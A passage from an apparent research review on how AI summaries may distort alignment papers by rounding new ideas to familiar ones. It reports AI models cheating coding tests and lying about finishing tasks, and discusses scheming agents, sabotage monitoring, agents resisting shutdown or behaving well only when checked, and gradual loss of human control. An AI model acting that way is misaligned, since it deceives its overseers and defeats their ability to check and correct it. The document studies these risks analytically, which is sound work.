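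The probability stops at 0.10 because the gains and losses then balance. Among 1,000 readers of whom 100 hold the new idea, about 75 of the 100 pass on a message that leads the next reader to the familiar idea. About 75 of the other 900 do the opposite. In general, if h is an idea and d is a message, and one reader's chance of holding each idea equals the prior, the next reader's chance is

> Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

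where both sums run over all possible messages. As Griffiths and Kalish explain, the original message is a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior has an effect at every step.

The result changes if readers always choose the likelier idea instead of sampling. When messages are 80% right, the new idea disappears at once, because even a message supporting it gives it a probability of only 0.31. When messages are 99% right, such a message raises that probability to 0.92, so readers choose whichever idea the message supports. In the long run, they hold each idea half the time, whatever their prior, as long as it gives the familiar idea a probability below 0.99.

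The familiar idea becomes more common if some messages fit both ideas equally well, because readers who receive one choose the familiar idea. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, its long-run share rises from 50% to 92% if one message in ten is ambiguous and the rest are 99% right. A summary that omits a paper's distinguishing claim is ambiguous in this way, so even occasional omissions could make a large difference over a long chain of summaries.

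Real digests don't fit the assumptions very well. Readers have different priors, and many compare several accounts. The original paper remains available, and anyone who opens it starts the chain again. It's also unclear whether a language model has a prior over ideas. At normal settings it samples words, which isn't the same as sampling beliefs about what a paper means.

### Chains of language models

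In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had six models pass along 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, for 50 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of the model rephrased the text, continued it or wrote a new one inspired by it. They measured where the texts ended up, without assuming that models have priors as people do.

They tracked toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each, they estimated how strongly the chain pulled texts toward a common value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the differences between the original texts would remain in full, and at 1, the final value would not depend on the original text.

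The pull was strongest for toxicity, which quickly converged to near zero. Open-ended instructions also made the pull stronger. It was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and rephrasing is the closest of the three tasks to summarising. Rephrased texts varied in positivity about as much as the originals did.

Larger models may have a weaker pull, since Llama 3 70B's was weaker than Llama 3 8B's. But Mixtral, also several times larger than the 8B model, had a stronger pull than Llama 3 70B.

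Results after one step poorly predicted results later in the chain. Reading difficulty, for example, hardly changed after one step but changed a lot over the whole chain. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who tested only one summary at a time could therefore choose the wrong model for a chain.

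In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues tested whether facts survive repeated translation. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times, using 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Another model split each result into separate claims and checked them against the original.

One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it reported that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, which had caused an explosion. Across the news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the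 models were trained on less Thai.

A chain can lose its source without moving toward anything readers already know, since the explosion isn't a more familiar version of the original story. Translation also adds errors that an English summary of an English paper would avoid. But the models still lost facts steadily when they only rephrased 30 of the news articles in English, and this loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 steps.

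Both experiments used models that are now old, and Mohamed and colleagues' main models had only seven or eight billion parameters. The experiments measured tone, difficulty, length or factual content, but not whether a text was still about the same research idea. A text could keep its tone and most of its facts while losing the one claim that made the idea new.

### How much depends on the instructions

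*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) questions whether experiments with groups of models reveal natural tendencies or just the effects of the prompts. It repeats another telephone game, in which 15 agents passed on a message. The original experimenters had told the agents to pass it on "as accurately as possible". Without those words in the prompt, the messages lost their original meaning significantly faster.

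In a third version, the agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible. Their results did not differ significantly from those of agents given no instruction about accuracy, though the difference was close to significant (p = 0.079). This does not show that agents given no such instruction do as badly as agents told to be inaccurate.

The replication didn't repeat Perez and colleagues' experiment, but their comparison of tasks also shows that instructions matter. In the translation chains, more restrictive prompts preserved more facts. Chains of models therefore don't all distort a text at the same rate. An automated newsletter prompted to be exciting may lose more of the original than one prompted to be accurate, and its readers rarely see the prompt.

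### Newer chains, including scientific findings

In 2026, Belem and colleagues tested repeated paraphrasing on sentences reporting scientific findings. Five smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, each paraphrased their own output up to five times. Most of the changes in how certain the sentences sounded came from the first paraphrase, and later ones added little.

Results differed for sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, and Belem and colleagues suggest that this may have given each paraphrase more to remove. If so, a heavily hedged alignment paper might be distorted more over several rounds of summarizing than an ordinary scientific finding.

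They also tested whether models shift claims toward their existing beliefs. They asked the models how much they agreed with each scientific finding, compared the answers with how the models had changed the finding's certainty, and found no meaningful relationship. This is some evidence against applying Griffiths and Kalish's result directly to language models, though a model could still confuse two ideas without having an opinion about whether either is true.

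Ghafouri and Ferrara used much longer chains. Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and passed on "the important parts" to a fresh copy of itself, and each copy did the same, for 100 steps in total. One text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, with 26 facts and other details to track. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but half the hedged statements disappeared after one step. Asking the model to rewrite the final version for a human reader did not restore the missing details.

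Another test looks much more like convergence to a shared prior. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their initial assertiveness scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the scores had converged from both ends to about 4.4, with only a trace of their original order.

In a third test, a passage gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data. By the end, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained, and the text had often become a general framework for thinking about the subject. Ghafouri and Ferrara detected the views by keyword, so they could have missed a brief paraphrase.

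Few research digests will have passed through 100 models, so the first few steps matter most. The newer chains and the worked example both show that much of the damage can come from the first summary. Later summaries may add little to that damage, but they can't repair it without going back to the source.

The test most relevant to familiar and unfamiliar ideas used political arguments. For each of two issues, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote two obvious arguments and two that are valid but less obvious. In the debate about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, for instance, the cost of housing was an obvious argument and lower carbon emissions a less obvious one. They sent each argument through a chain alone, and also sent all four arguments on an issue through together.

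The obvious arguments had little or no advantage when each argument was summarized alone. When the arguments were summarized together, the summaries kept an average of 25% of the key concepts from the obvious arguments, compared with 14% from the others. The summaries kept 34% of the environmental argument's key concepts when it was summarized alone, but only 14% when it was summarized with other arguments.

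Something similar could happen to a paper that explains its new idea by comparing it with a famous one, since both ideas then compete for space in every later summary. But the experiment used only eight arguments, all written for it, and the difference in how much competition harmed the two kinds of argument was not statistically significant.

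## Which alignment ideas are easily mistaken for older ones, and what is lost?

No published test appears to have measured how often AI summaries of alignment papers replace a new idea with a familiar one. The summaries quoted below are invented to show how this mistake could happen.

The closest experiment, in *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, used made-up languages. Three Claude models each worked out the grammar of 48 languages from 100 example translations per language, then summarised the rules for a weaker model. With the best summaries, which came from Opus 4.8, the weaker model translated 43% of new phrases correctly, about as many as when it had all 100 examples (40%). Sonnet 4.6 could translate nearly as well as Opus, but its best summaries helped the weaker model only about as much as 15 examples, so a model can learn something without being able to pass it on.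 The experimenters built the languages from features of real ones because they thought the models would have strong expectations about how languages work. They left for future work whether summaries get worse when a finding contradicts what the summariser expects, which is the most important question for whether summaries round new ideas to familiar ones.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists about 800 links, sorted by research agenda. A commenter complained that it linked correctly to three pieces of their team's work but gave them titles that didn't exist. They described the titles as "plausible-sounding composites" of the team's themes and suspected a language model. The reviewers say they wrote the review themselves and have noted where they used language models. Inventing titles is a different fault from rounding new ideas to familiar ones, and one complaint isn't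 enough to tell how common either is.

### Misleading research by AI that isn't scheming

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan for making very powerful AI safe. Developers would build AI agents that can do alignment research, and confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. These agents would help align the next generation, which would help align the one after that, with people handing over more of the work each time. Each round would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these assessments could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent is sabotaging the research.

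Their argument starts with "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success. Some, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise, but others are hard because people's judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these hard tasks. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about what a powerful AI would do in that position. Agents trained on people's ratings of such judgements will learn people's mistakes too.

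Human researchers also make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training agents to win approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They can produce more research than people have time to check, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but in alignment, developers might discover them only after deploying a dangerous AI.

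A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that each paper doubles the odds that the agent isn't scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent papers would raise them to 1,024 to 1, leaving about a 0.1% chance of scheming. But suppose that someone who has read all ten still sees a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong and that the papers therefore reveal nothing. The chance of scheming is then

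> 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

This is about a hundred times higher, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

Two readers of the LessWrong post *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the team's own summary of the paper, raised objections. One expected people to know that much AI research is poor and to trust all of it less, so that millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is plausible, but trusting each paper less isn't enough if people still treat the papers as independent, because many weak papers can together make them nearly certain. The other reader, who works on testing physical AI systems, argued that engineers can measure whether their tests have covered the situations that matter, so less of the work depends on unaided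 judgement, but accepted that this doesn't solve the problem of combining correlated evidence.

### The same paper as a warning about scheming

Here is an invented summary that rounds the paper to a better-known idea:

Developers hope to use AI agents to automate alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the agents could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments, with mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A scheming agent could undermine the research, so the plan depends on the first agents not scheming.

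The paper supports everything in the summary, but most readers will conclude that the danger comes from agents that deceive their developers, which is a familiar idea. Bowkis and colleagues mention sabotage only to set it aside. The summary leaves out their claim that the danger remains even when no agent is scheming, that its cause is flawed human judgement, and that sound papers may add up to a false conclusion.

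The paper's vocabulary makes this mistake easy because it uses "scheming" both for something the research agents are assumed not to do and for the subject of the safety assessment. A summary could use the word accurately without making clear which agents it refers to. The definition is also narrow enough that an agent can occasionally cheat on a task without counting as a schemer, so an agent that isn't scheming may still behave badly.

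The two readings call for different remedies. Bowkis and colleagues see two main candidate remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. The other is scalable oversight, which often means breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. The table compares these with two common responses to scheming, and its entries are inferences from the argument, not test results.

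| Response | If the agents are scheming | If they aren't, but their research contains hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents for scheming before using them | Could keep schemers out of the research | Doesn't help, because the agents pass |
| Monitor agents for sabotage | Could catch it | Doesn't help, because there is none |
| Train on easier tasks | A schemer could have the skill and not use it | Could help, if researchers can predict which skills carry over |
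| Break up hard judgements | Could help | Could help, if people can combine the answers correctly |

The last row shows that the remedies overlap, so a reader who has the wrong problem in mind may still support something useful. Mistaking the new idea for an older one would do the most damage in the first two rows. A developer who read only the invented summary could test its agents, find no scheming, and confidently hand the research over to them, even though the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise already includes that test.

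### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, who named the habit of rounding new ideas off to familiar ones, also helped introduce an idea that readers could easily mistake for an older one. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it from them.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Shops offer coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because their work is useful to someone. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and represented.

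If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those reasons weaken. Companies that insist on human workers lose to competitors that use AI. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to use politics to protect their place in the economy.

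The familiar neighbour is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems rapidly seize control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, treats this as the conventional account of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. An invented summary could confuse the two like this:

> AI systems could gradually gain control of the economy, culture and the state, until humanity permanently loses its influence over them.

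The summary keeps the word "gradually", which is the easiest difference to notice, but a reader could take it to mean the usual takeover, with AI systems that want power acquiring it in stages. The summary omits the claim that competition between companies and between countries would be enough, without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It also omits Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be sufficient.

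A government that fears an AI takeover might spend its entire AI safety budget on testing models for deception and dangerous abilities before their release. Under gradual disempowerment, people could still lose their influence even if every model passed those tests. Kulveit and colleagues call for other work, such as measuring how much influence people have already lost and finding ways to protect what remains. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control has to happen after AI is already in use, by controlling how society adopts it and making sure that people's needs are met, because the loss has no single culprit or defining event.

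Gradual loss of control can be mistaken for mass unemployment as well as for sudden takeover. The flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization* could give this impression because it shows one version of the idea, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford the basics. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "relative disempowerment", in which people remain wealthy, perhaps through a universal basic income, but have less and less say in what the economy does. Generous welfare payments would prevent the poverty in the flowchart but not this loss of influence.

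### Instrumental convergence and power-seeking

Kulveit's list of confusions also includes instrumental convergence and power-seeking. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Power-seeking is behaviour in which a system tries to gain or keep resources and influence. Neither idea is new, but instrumental convergence is more abstract and probably easier to lose.

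Either of the two ideas can apply without the other. An agent can have an instrumental reason to do something that doesn't look like a grab for power. For example, the website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists as a problem that an agent pursuing a goal has instrumental reasons to resist shutdown or modification. An agent might resist modification just by behaving well whenever it expects its developers to be checking. A developer who equates the two ideas might look only for attempts to acquire money or computing power, find none, and decide that the agent can safely be corrected later.

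An AI system might seek power because it has a goal that power would help it achieve, or because it is imitating stories about power-hungry AI in its training data, a possibility that some researchers study. If it is imitating those stories, removing them from the data could help. If the behaviour follows from having a goal at all, removing them would do little, and developers would have to change how the system pursues its goals or make it willing to accept correction. A summary that reports only "power-seeking" omits which cause the paper studied, and the right response depends on that cause.

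This pair may matter less than the other two. Some researchers define power so broadly that avoiding shutdown counts as seeking it, which removes much of the difference. A commenter on Kulveit's essay also couldn't see how people would confuse these ideas, and asked for examples. Of the confusions Kulveit lists, the commenter had noticed something like only one, in which people take various stories about feedback loops to be about an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI). The commenter found it equally unclear how people would mistake embodied cognition, which is about the body's role in thinking, for embedded agency, which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Confusions that are possible in theory may be rare among people who know the field, but nobody has counted how often they occur.

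### Why alignment papers may be vulnerable

Alignment researchers often have to invent terms, which summaries can easily replace with familiar ones. Bowkis and colleagues chose "overall safety assessment" because it covers more than a "safety case", the established term for a structured argument that a system is safe. An overall safety assessment can also be a single person's judgement. A summary that used "safety case" instead would be easier to read but would suggest that their warning applies only to formal documents. "Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" could similarly become "difficult tasks", although experts can reliably check the results of many difficult tasks, such as proving a theorem.

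Many of these papers also present arguments, with no main result that fits in a number. A reader can check a summary of a drug trial against the reported effect, but the central claim of Bowkis and colleagues is a conditional ("even when agents are not scheming"), with no figure to check. The most striking numbers in their paper come from other sources and concern impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues use these numbers as examples of errors in current models' work. A summariser looking for something concrete might well pick them, and they sound like evidence of scheming.

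A few famous stories may also dominate the text about AI risk that models are trained on. Kulveit and colleagues write that discussions focus largely on deliberate misuse and on misaligned systems that suddenly turn on people, and that these scenarios have motivated most of the work on existential risk, though this is their impression rather than a count of texts. The *Shallow review* suggests that research itself is more varied. It lists 13 outputs on aligning things other than single agents, such as institutions and economies, and 7 on tests for scheming, though work relevant to scheming also appears under other headings. But models are also trained on news and fiction, which may be less varied. If so, a story as well known as AI takeover could influence even the summary of a paper that never mentions it, much as remembered papers influenced models' answers in *Language Models Make New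 Research Sound Old*.

Human reviewers have trouble with unfamiliar work too. The *Shallow review* spent only about two hours on each entry. It tried to include early-stage ideas that are hard to explain, but says it mostly failed and ended up with "legible work on legible problems". A model trained on such overviews would see less of the work that most needs careful description.

### What may protect them

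Bowkis and colleagues put their distinguishing claim in the second sentence of their abstract, and the team's LessWrong summary keeps it. This placement is probably the best protection a paper can have against being mistaken for older work. *Not too long do read* found that models tend to stay close to the abstract's wording when they write very short summaries of biomedical papers. A model that copied that second sentence would preserve the main point even without understanding why it mattered. The title *Gradual Disempowerment* offers similar protection, but only for the paper's point about speed.

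Summaries of alignment research may also be more faithful because the field is unsettled. When asked directly for a summary, every model that Zahraei and colleagues tested was faithful to at least 86.6% of documents on contested political, historical and scientific questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to only 30.7% of these documents when it had to reason step by step first. An unsettled field also doesn't protect against omissions, such as those in the invented summary of Bowkis and colleagues' paper.

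Comparing a new idea with a familiar one can preserve what is different about it. One reader of the LessWrong post compared the warning about correlated evidence to investors getting into trouble by treating correlated risks as independent. The reader knew the problem from finance but had never applied it to safety evaluations. The comparison works because it keeps the distinguishing claim, that the combination can fail even when the parts are sound. Another reader had hoped that AI would build a whole new theory of alignment, and wondered whether the paper was only about AI running safety tests on its successors. This reader asked, "Did I misunderstand something?" under the authors' own post, where they might correct any misunderstanding.

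### When is it fair to group ideas together?

People also compress alignment research heavily. The forum post *A one-sentence guide to technical AI alignment ideas* reduces many proposals to "use AI to help supervise AI". The post calls this "cartoonish compression", labels itself excessively lossy and links to longer reviews for readers who want to judge which methods will work. A newcomer who wants a rough overview of the field loses little, and can see from the label that details are missing. An AI digest could make the same simplification without a label, and its reader would have no reason to suspect that the phrase covered several ideas.

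The phrase "use AI to help supervise AI" fits both debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Whether it is fair to group them depends on what the reader does with the grouping. Debate relies on true claims being easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, while weak-to-strong generalisation relies on the stronger model learning something better than its supervisor's mistakes. An experiment showing that judges often fall for false arguments would count against debate but not directly against weak-to-strong generalisation. A funder who had grouped the two might abandon both because of that result.

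Bowkis and colleagues discuss debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling together, although these proposals work in different ways. Their reason is that all three rely on a person judging each small part of a problem correctly, and none has a good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. Because they state this shared flaw, a defender of debate can check whether it applies. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly groups several gradual scenarios by a shared assumption, but notes that some are about people losing influence and others about uninterrupted progress towards a technological singularity. Readers of either paper can still tell the grouped ideas apart and see which criticisms apply to all of them.

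## Who reads alignment research through AI summaries, and how do summaries change what readers believe?

A summary that makes a new idea sound familiar does harm only if someone relies on it. Surveys suggest that many researchers now use AI for part of their reading, although the figures cover research in general, not alignment specifically.

In 2025 the academic publisher Elsevier surveyed 3,200 researchers worldwide. According to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, an article on the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, about 58% used AI, 61% mainly used it to find recent research, and 51% found it useful for collecting and summarising literature. The last two figures are presumably percentages of AI users, since 61% is more than 58%. If so, about 30% of all respondents found AI useful for collecting and summarising literature.

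Springer Nature's more recent survey drew more than 10,400 responses. Nearly half of the researchers often used AI to gather information and edit text, according to *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026). Neither survey counted people who read an AI summary instead of the paper. Someone who asks a chatbot to find papers may then read them in full, and someone may ask for a summary only to decide whether to read the paper.

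Peer reviewers matter more than most readers because their opinion decides whether a paper is published. The publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 researchers on reviewing. Of the reviewers, 53% used AI in their work, and summarising manuscripts was one of the main uses (NextShark, *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*). The share ranged from 77% in China to 46% in Europe and 31% in North America (NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers*, 2026), so a worldwide average is a poor guide to a small field whose researchers work mostly in a few countries. Springer Nature's respondents used AI less for reviewing than for gathering information. This is consistent with Frontiers' figure, which may include occasional users.

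One reason to read alignment research through AI summaries is the number of papers. The preprint server arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that it received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice the monthly number two years earlier. That is more than 1,300 a day. Only a small fraction are about alignment, but alignment researchers also have to follow machine learning more broadly. The amount to read could grow, since Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce more alignment research than people have time to check.

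### People who work on policy

The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management surveyed 322 of its members in spring 2026. In the past year, 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis, and a third used one every day, according to PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026). Most had taught themselves to use these tools, and 16% had received training from an employer or university. Accuracy, reliability or usefulness was a reason not to use the tools more for 80% of them.

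These respondents study policy, and the survey doesn't measure how legislators or ministry officials read. "Research or policy analysis" also covers much more than summaries. But officials often learn about research from people like these. If a policy researcher reads an AI digest of an alignment paper and then writes a briefing, the researcher passes on whatever was in the digest, and an official who reads the briefing may be relying on an AI summary without knowing it.

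### A reader, an author and GPT-5

At least one alignment proposal has reached a reader through an AI summary. A reader on an alignment forum commented that a long paper's abstract gave too little feel for the content for people to judge whether the paper was worth the effort. The reader had uploaded the PDF to GPT-5 and asked what an abbreviation in the abstract stood for, and what ideas lay behind the paper's account of "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system a goal that matches what people want. GPT-5 wrote a couple of pages in reply, and the reader suggested that a more readable version could go into the abstract.

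The author objected that chatbots "don't really understand" what they read or write, so their summaries are "not going to be particularly reliable". The author saw no real substitute for reading the whole paper. But they also added a short summary taken from the paper's introduction, and the reader replied that it helped.

The author was objecting to chatbot summaries in general and did not point to a mistake in this one, which may have been accurate. The reader's complaint was also reasonable, since someone who can't tell from an abstract what a paper is about probably won't read 50 pages to find out. The case shows how readers can end up learning about a paper through a digest without any newsletter or company deciding that they should. If the reader had posted GPT-5's pages as the new abstract, later readers might have taken them for the author's own account.

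### A wrong summary can replace what people saw

A bad summary might mislead even someone who has read the paper. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested a similar possibility with a video in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They adapted a 1978 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed people slides of a car accident and then misled some of them about a road sign.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno first had two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, describe two 25-second animated clips in which a red car hits a pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that the models were told to be factual and neutral, and that 19 of their 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone. Two short cartoons are a narrow test, and a model that misreads video may still read text well.

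People then watched one of the clips, which differed mainly in whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later they read a summary and answered 12 questions about the clip, each with two possible answers. The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to name the wrong sign, so the models did not make this error themselves.

Among the 328 participants who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one and 50% expected from guessing. Nearly everyone (96.6%) remembered whether the clip showed day or night, so they hadn't forgotten the clip as a whole.

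The 39-point gap probably overstates the damage, because it compares the misleading summary with an accurate one that named the right sign, which would have helped people who had forgotten it. Some of those who gave the wrong answer may also have had no memory of the sign and trusted the summary, which is sensible when a text has been right about everything else. The timing may have increased the effect too. In the 1978 experiments, misleading information did more harm just before the test than straight after the accident, and Sim, Eiger and Kohno's participants read the summary just before the questions. A referee who read a paper last week and skims a summary of it before writing the report is in much the same position.

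Knowing that an AI wrote a summary does not seem to protect readers from its errors. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that participants were misled about equally often whether they learned that an AI or a person had written their summary. How much they trusted AI made no difference either. This suggests that a wrong summary by a person would do as much harm as one by a model, and that AI mainly changes how many summaries there are and how often they are wrong.

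### Does the same happen with text?

Two studies used written sources, which are closer to research papers than videos are, and their results conflict. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, an AI-generated police report containing errors made their memory of the incident worse.

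Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, in *Slip Through the Chat*, compared misleading summaries of articles with misleading chatbot conversations about them. The summaries produced only slightly more false memories than honest summaries or no AI at all, a difference that could easily be chance, according to PsyPost. Each condition had 36 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The conversations clearly increased false memories. This is relevant to alignment papers because people often ask a chatbot questions about a paper instead of asking for one summary. However, the study's chatbots were instructed to mislead, unlike ordinary ones.

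These experiments all inserted a falsehood, such as the wrong sign, whereas a rounded summary may only leave something out. People may resist an omission better, since nothing in the text contradicts what they remember, or worse, since nothing prompts them to compare. The experiments can't show which. The participants had also seen the source, but most readers of a digest never open the paper, so they have no memory of it to distort.

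Some readers open the paper after reading a summary, and for them it matters whether the first impression lasts. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews along with customers' own reviews, in different orders. Whichever came first had the most influence on their opinion of the product. Customers' reviews could change an opinion formed from the AI summary, but the summary could not change one formed from the reviews. People also tended to underestimate how much the AI summary had affected them.

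That result is fairly encouraging for someone who reads the digest before the paper, because the source had more influence than the summary in either order. In the road-sign experiment, the later summary had more influence, probably because the tasks were different. Wang and colleagues asked for an opinion of a product, whereas participants in the road-sign experiment had to recall one detail from a day or two before. A paper's distinguishing claim can be that kind of detail, which a reader noticed last week and may not be sure about today. Reviews are also easier to read than a paper, and a reader who expects a paper about mesa-optimizers may skim the sentence that would have corrected them.

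### What model readers advised

Zyskind studied a different effect, on decisions about whether to pursue a research project. Besides measuring the reporting gap, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* describes a test in which AI models stood in for researchers. Each model read a research question and another model's answer about whether anyone had studied it, then recommended pursuing the project as new, pursuing it while explaining how it differs from earlier work, or dropping it. The test used the six systems' 240 answers to the 40 open conference questions.

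The readers advised explaining the difference in 23% of cases when the answer plainly called the question open, and in 84% when it did not, which nearly always meant that it hedged. The wording of the answer made a large difference to the advice even for the same project. Thirty of the questions had received both kinds of answer from different systems, and on those the readers gave the advice 53 percentage points more often when the answer didn't plainly call the question open. Some of the overall gap might arise because questions closer to existing research get more hedged answers, and those projects would need more explaining anyway.

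The answers changed how much the project seemed to add, but only one in 240 led a reader to recommend dropping it. Readers also mostly understood that the question was open. On average, they put the chance that an earlier study existed only four points higher than the answering model had.

It's hard to say how much harm this does. Nearly any researcher would be well advised to explain how a project differs from earlier work, and doing so may improve the paper. The harm would come when projects compete. For example, a panel that can fund one proposal in ten may not reject a proposal for being "new, but with close earlier work", but it may rank that proposal below one that sounds entirely new.

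The readers were models, and the results depended on which models were used. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra read the same answers and advised explaining the difference after 96% of the unclear answers and 46% of the clear ones. The two pairs differed by 23 points on the clear answers, so the percentages shouldn't be used as estimates of how people would respond. Zyskind acknowledges that the effect on real researchers' decisions is untested.

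### Drexler's account of the damage

Nobody appears to have measured whether rounded summaries change decisions about grants, papers or laws, so any account of that harm has to rely on reasoning. *When Ideas Round to False*, by Eric Drexler, an engineer whose own proposal suffered from being simplified, is a useful starting point. It describes how ideas lose their conditions, mechanism or structure as they spread, until the popular version is false.

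People may accept the false version of an idea because the original was credible. In one of Drexler's examples, doctors had seen low rates of opioid addiction among selected hospital patients who took the drugs briefly under supervision. This became the belief that patients in real pain don't get addicted, which supported long-term prescribing and contributed to a wave of overdose deaths.

People may also see that the popular version of an idea is false and reject the original along with it. When this happens across a whole society, experts correctly keep debunking the popular version and so become the most effective opponents of the original idea, which they have never examined. Drexler calls this gatekeepers misfiring.

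The main case is molecular manufacturing. In the 1980s and 1990s, Drexler explored whether tiny machines could guide chemical reactions by controlling how molecules move and meet, as enzymes do in cells. The popular press turned this into robots with fingers that pick up single atoms and stack them like toy bricks. Chemists correctly said this was impossible, because atoms that form strong bonds can't be picked up and put down. In 2001, Drexler objected to that description in the same issue of *Scientific American* in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley used it. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the technical arguments "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". By then the field's reputation had suffered, and Drexler thinks it hasn't recovered.

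This account comes from an interested party describing a personal defeat. The committee also called the devices "as-yet unrealizable", so someone could have read the original proposal carefully and still declined to fund it. The case does support the narrower point that an expert can correctly refute something nobody proposed.

When a new alignment idea is rounded to a familiar one, the familiar idea is usually respectable, whereas in Drexler's cases it is a cartoon. A reader who takes mesa-optimizers seriously can still dismiss a paper on conflicting subagents because it sounds like a paper on mesa-optimizers, and the field already has one. Drexler's account doesn't cover this harm, which may be the most common one, since nobody bothers to debunk or defend an idea that sounds sensible and slightly dull.

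### Grants, reviews and laws

Suppose a funder reads a digest that describes a proposal to study conflicts between subagents as work on mesa-optimizers. If the funder already pays for such work, the proposal looks like a duplicate. If the funder thinks mesa-optimizers are unlikely to matter, the proposal looks unpromising, which is the mistaken rejection Drexler describes. A funder who is keen on mesa-optimizers might pay for it, and the rounding would then have helped the new idea. But mistaken rejections are hard to discover, because research that nobody did leaves no results to compare with the digest, and the applicant may never learn why the proposal was rejected.

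Peer review has better protection. The reviewer has the whole paper, several people read it, and authors can often reply. That protection depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. With invented numbers, suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing the distinguishing claim. If they read independently, the chance that all three miss it is

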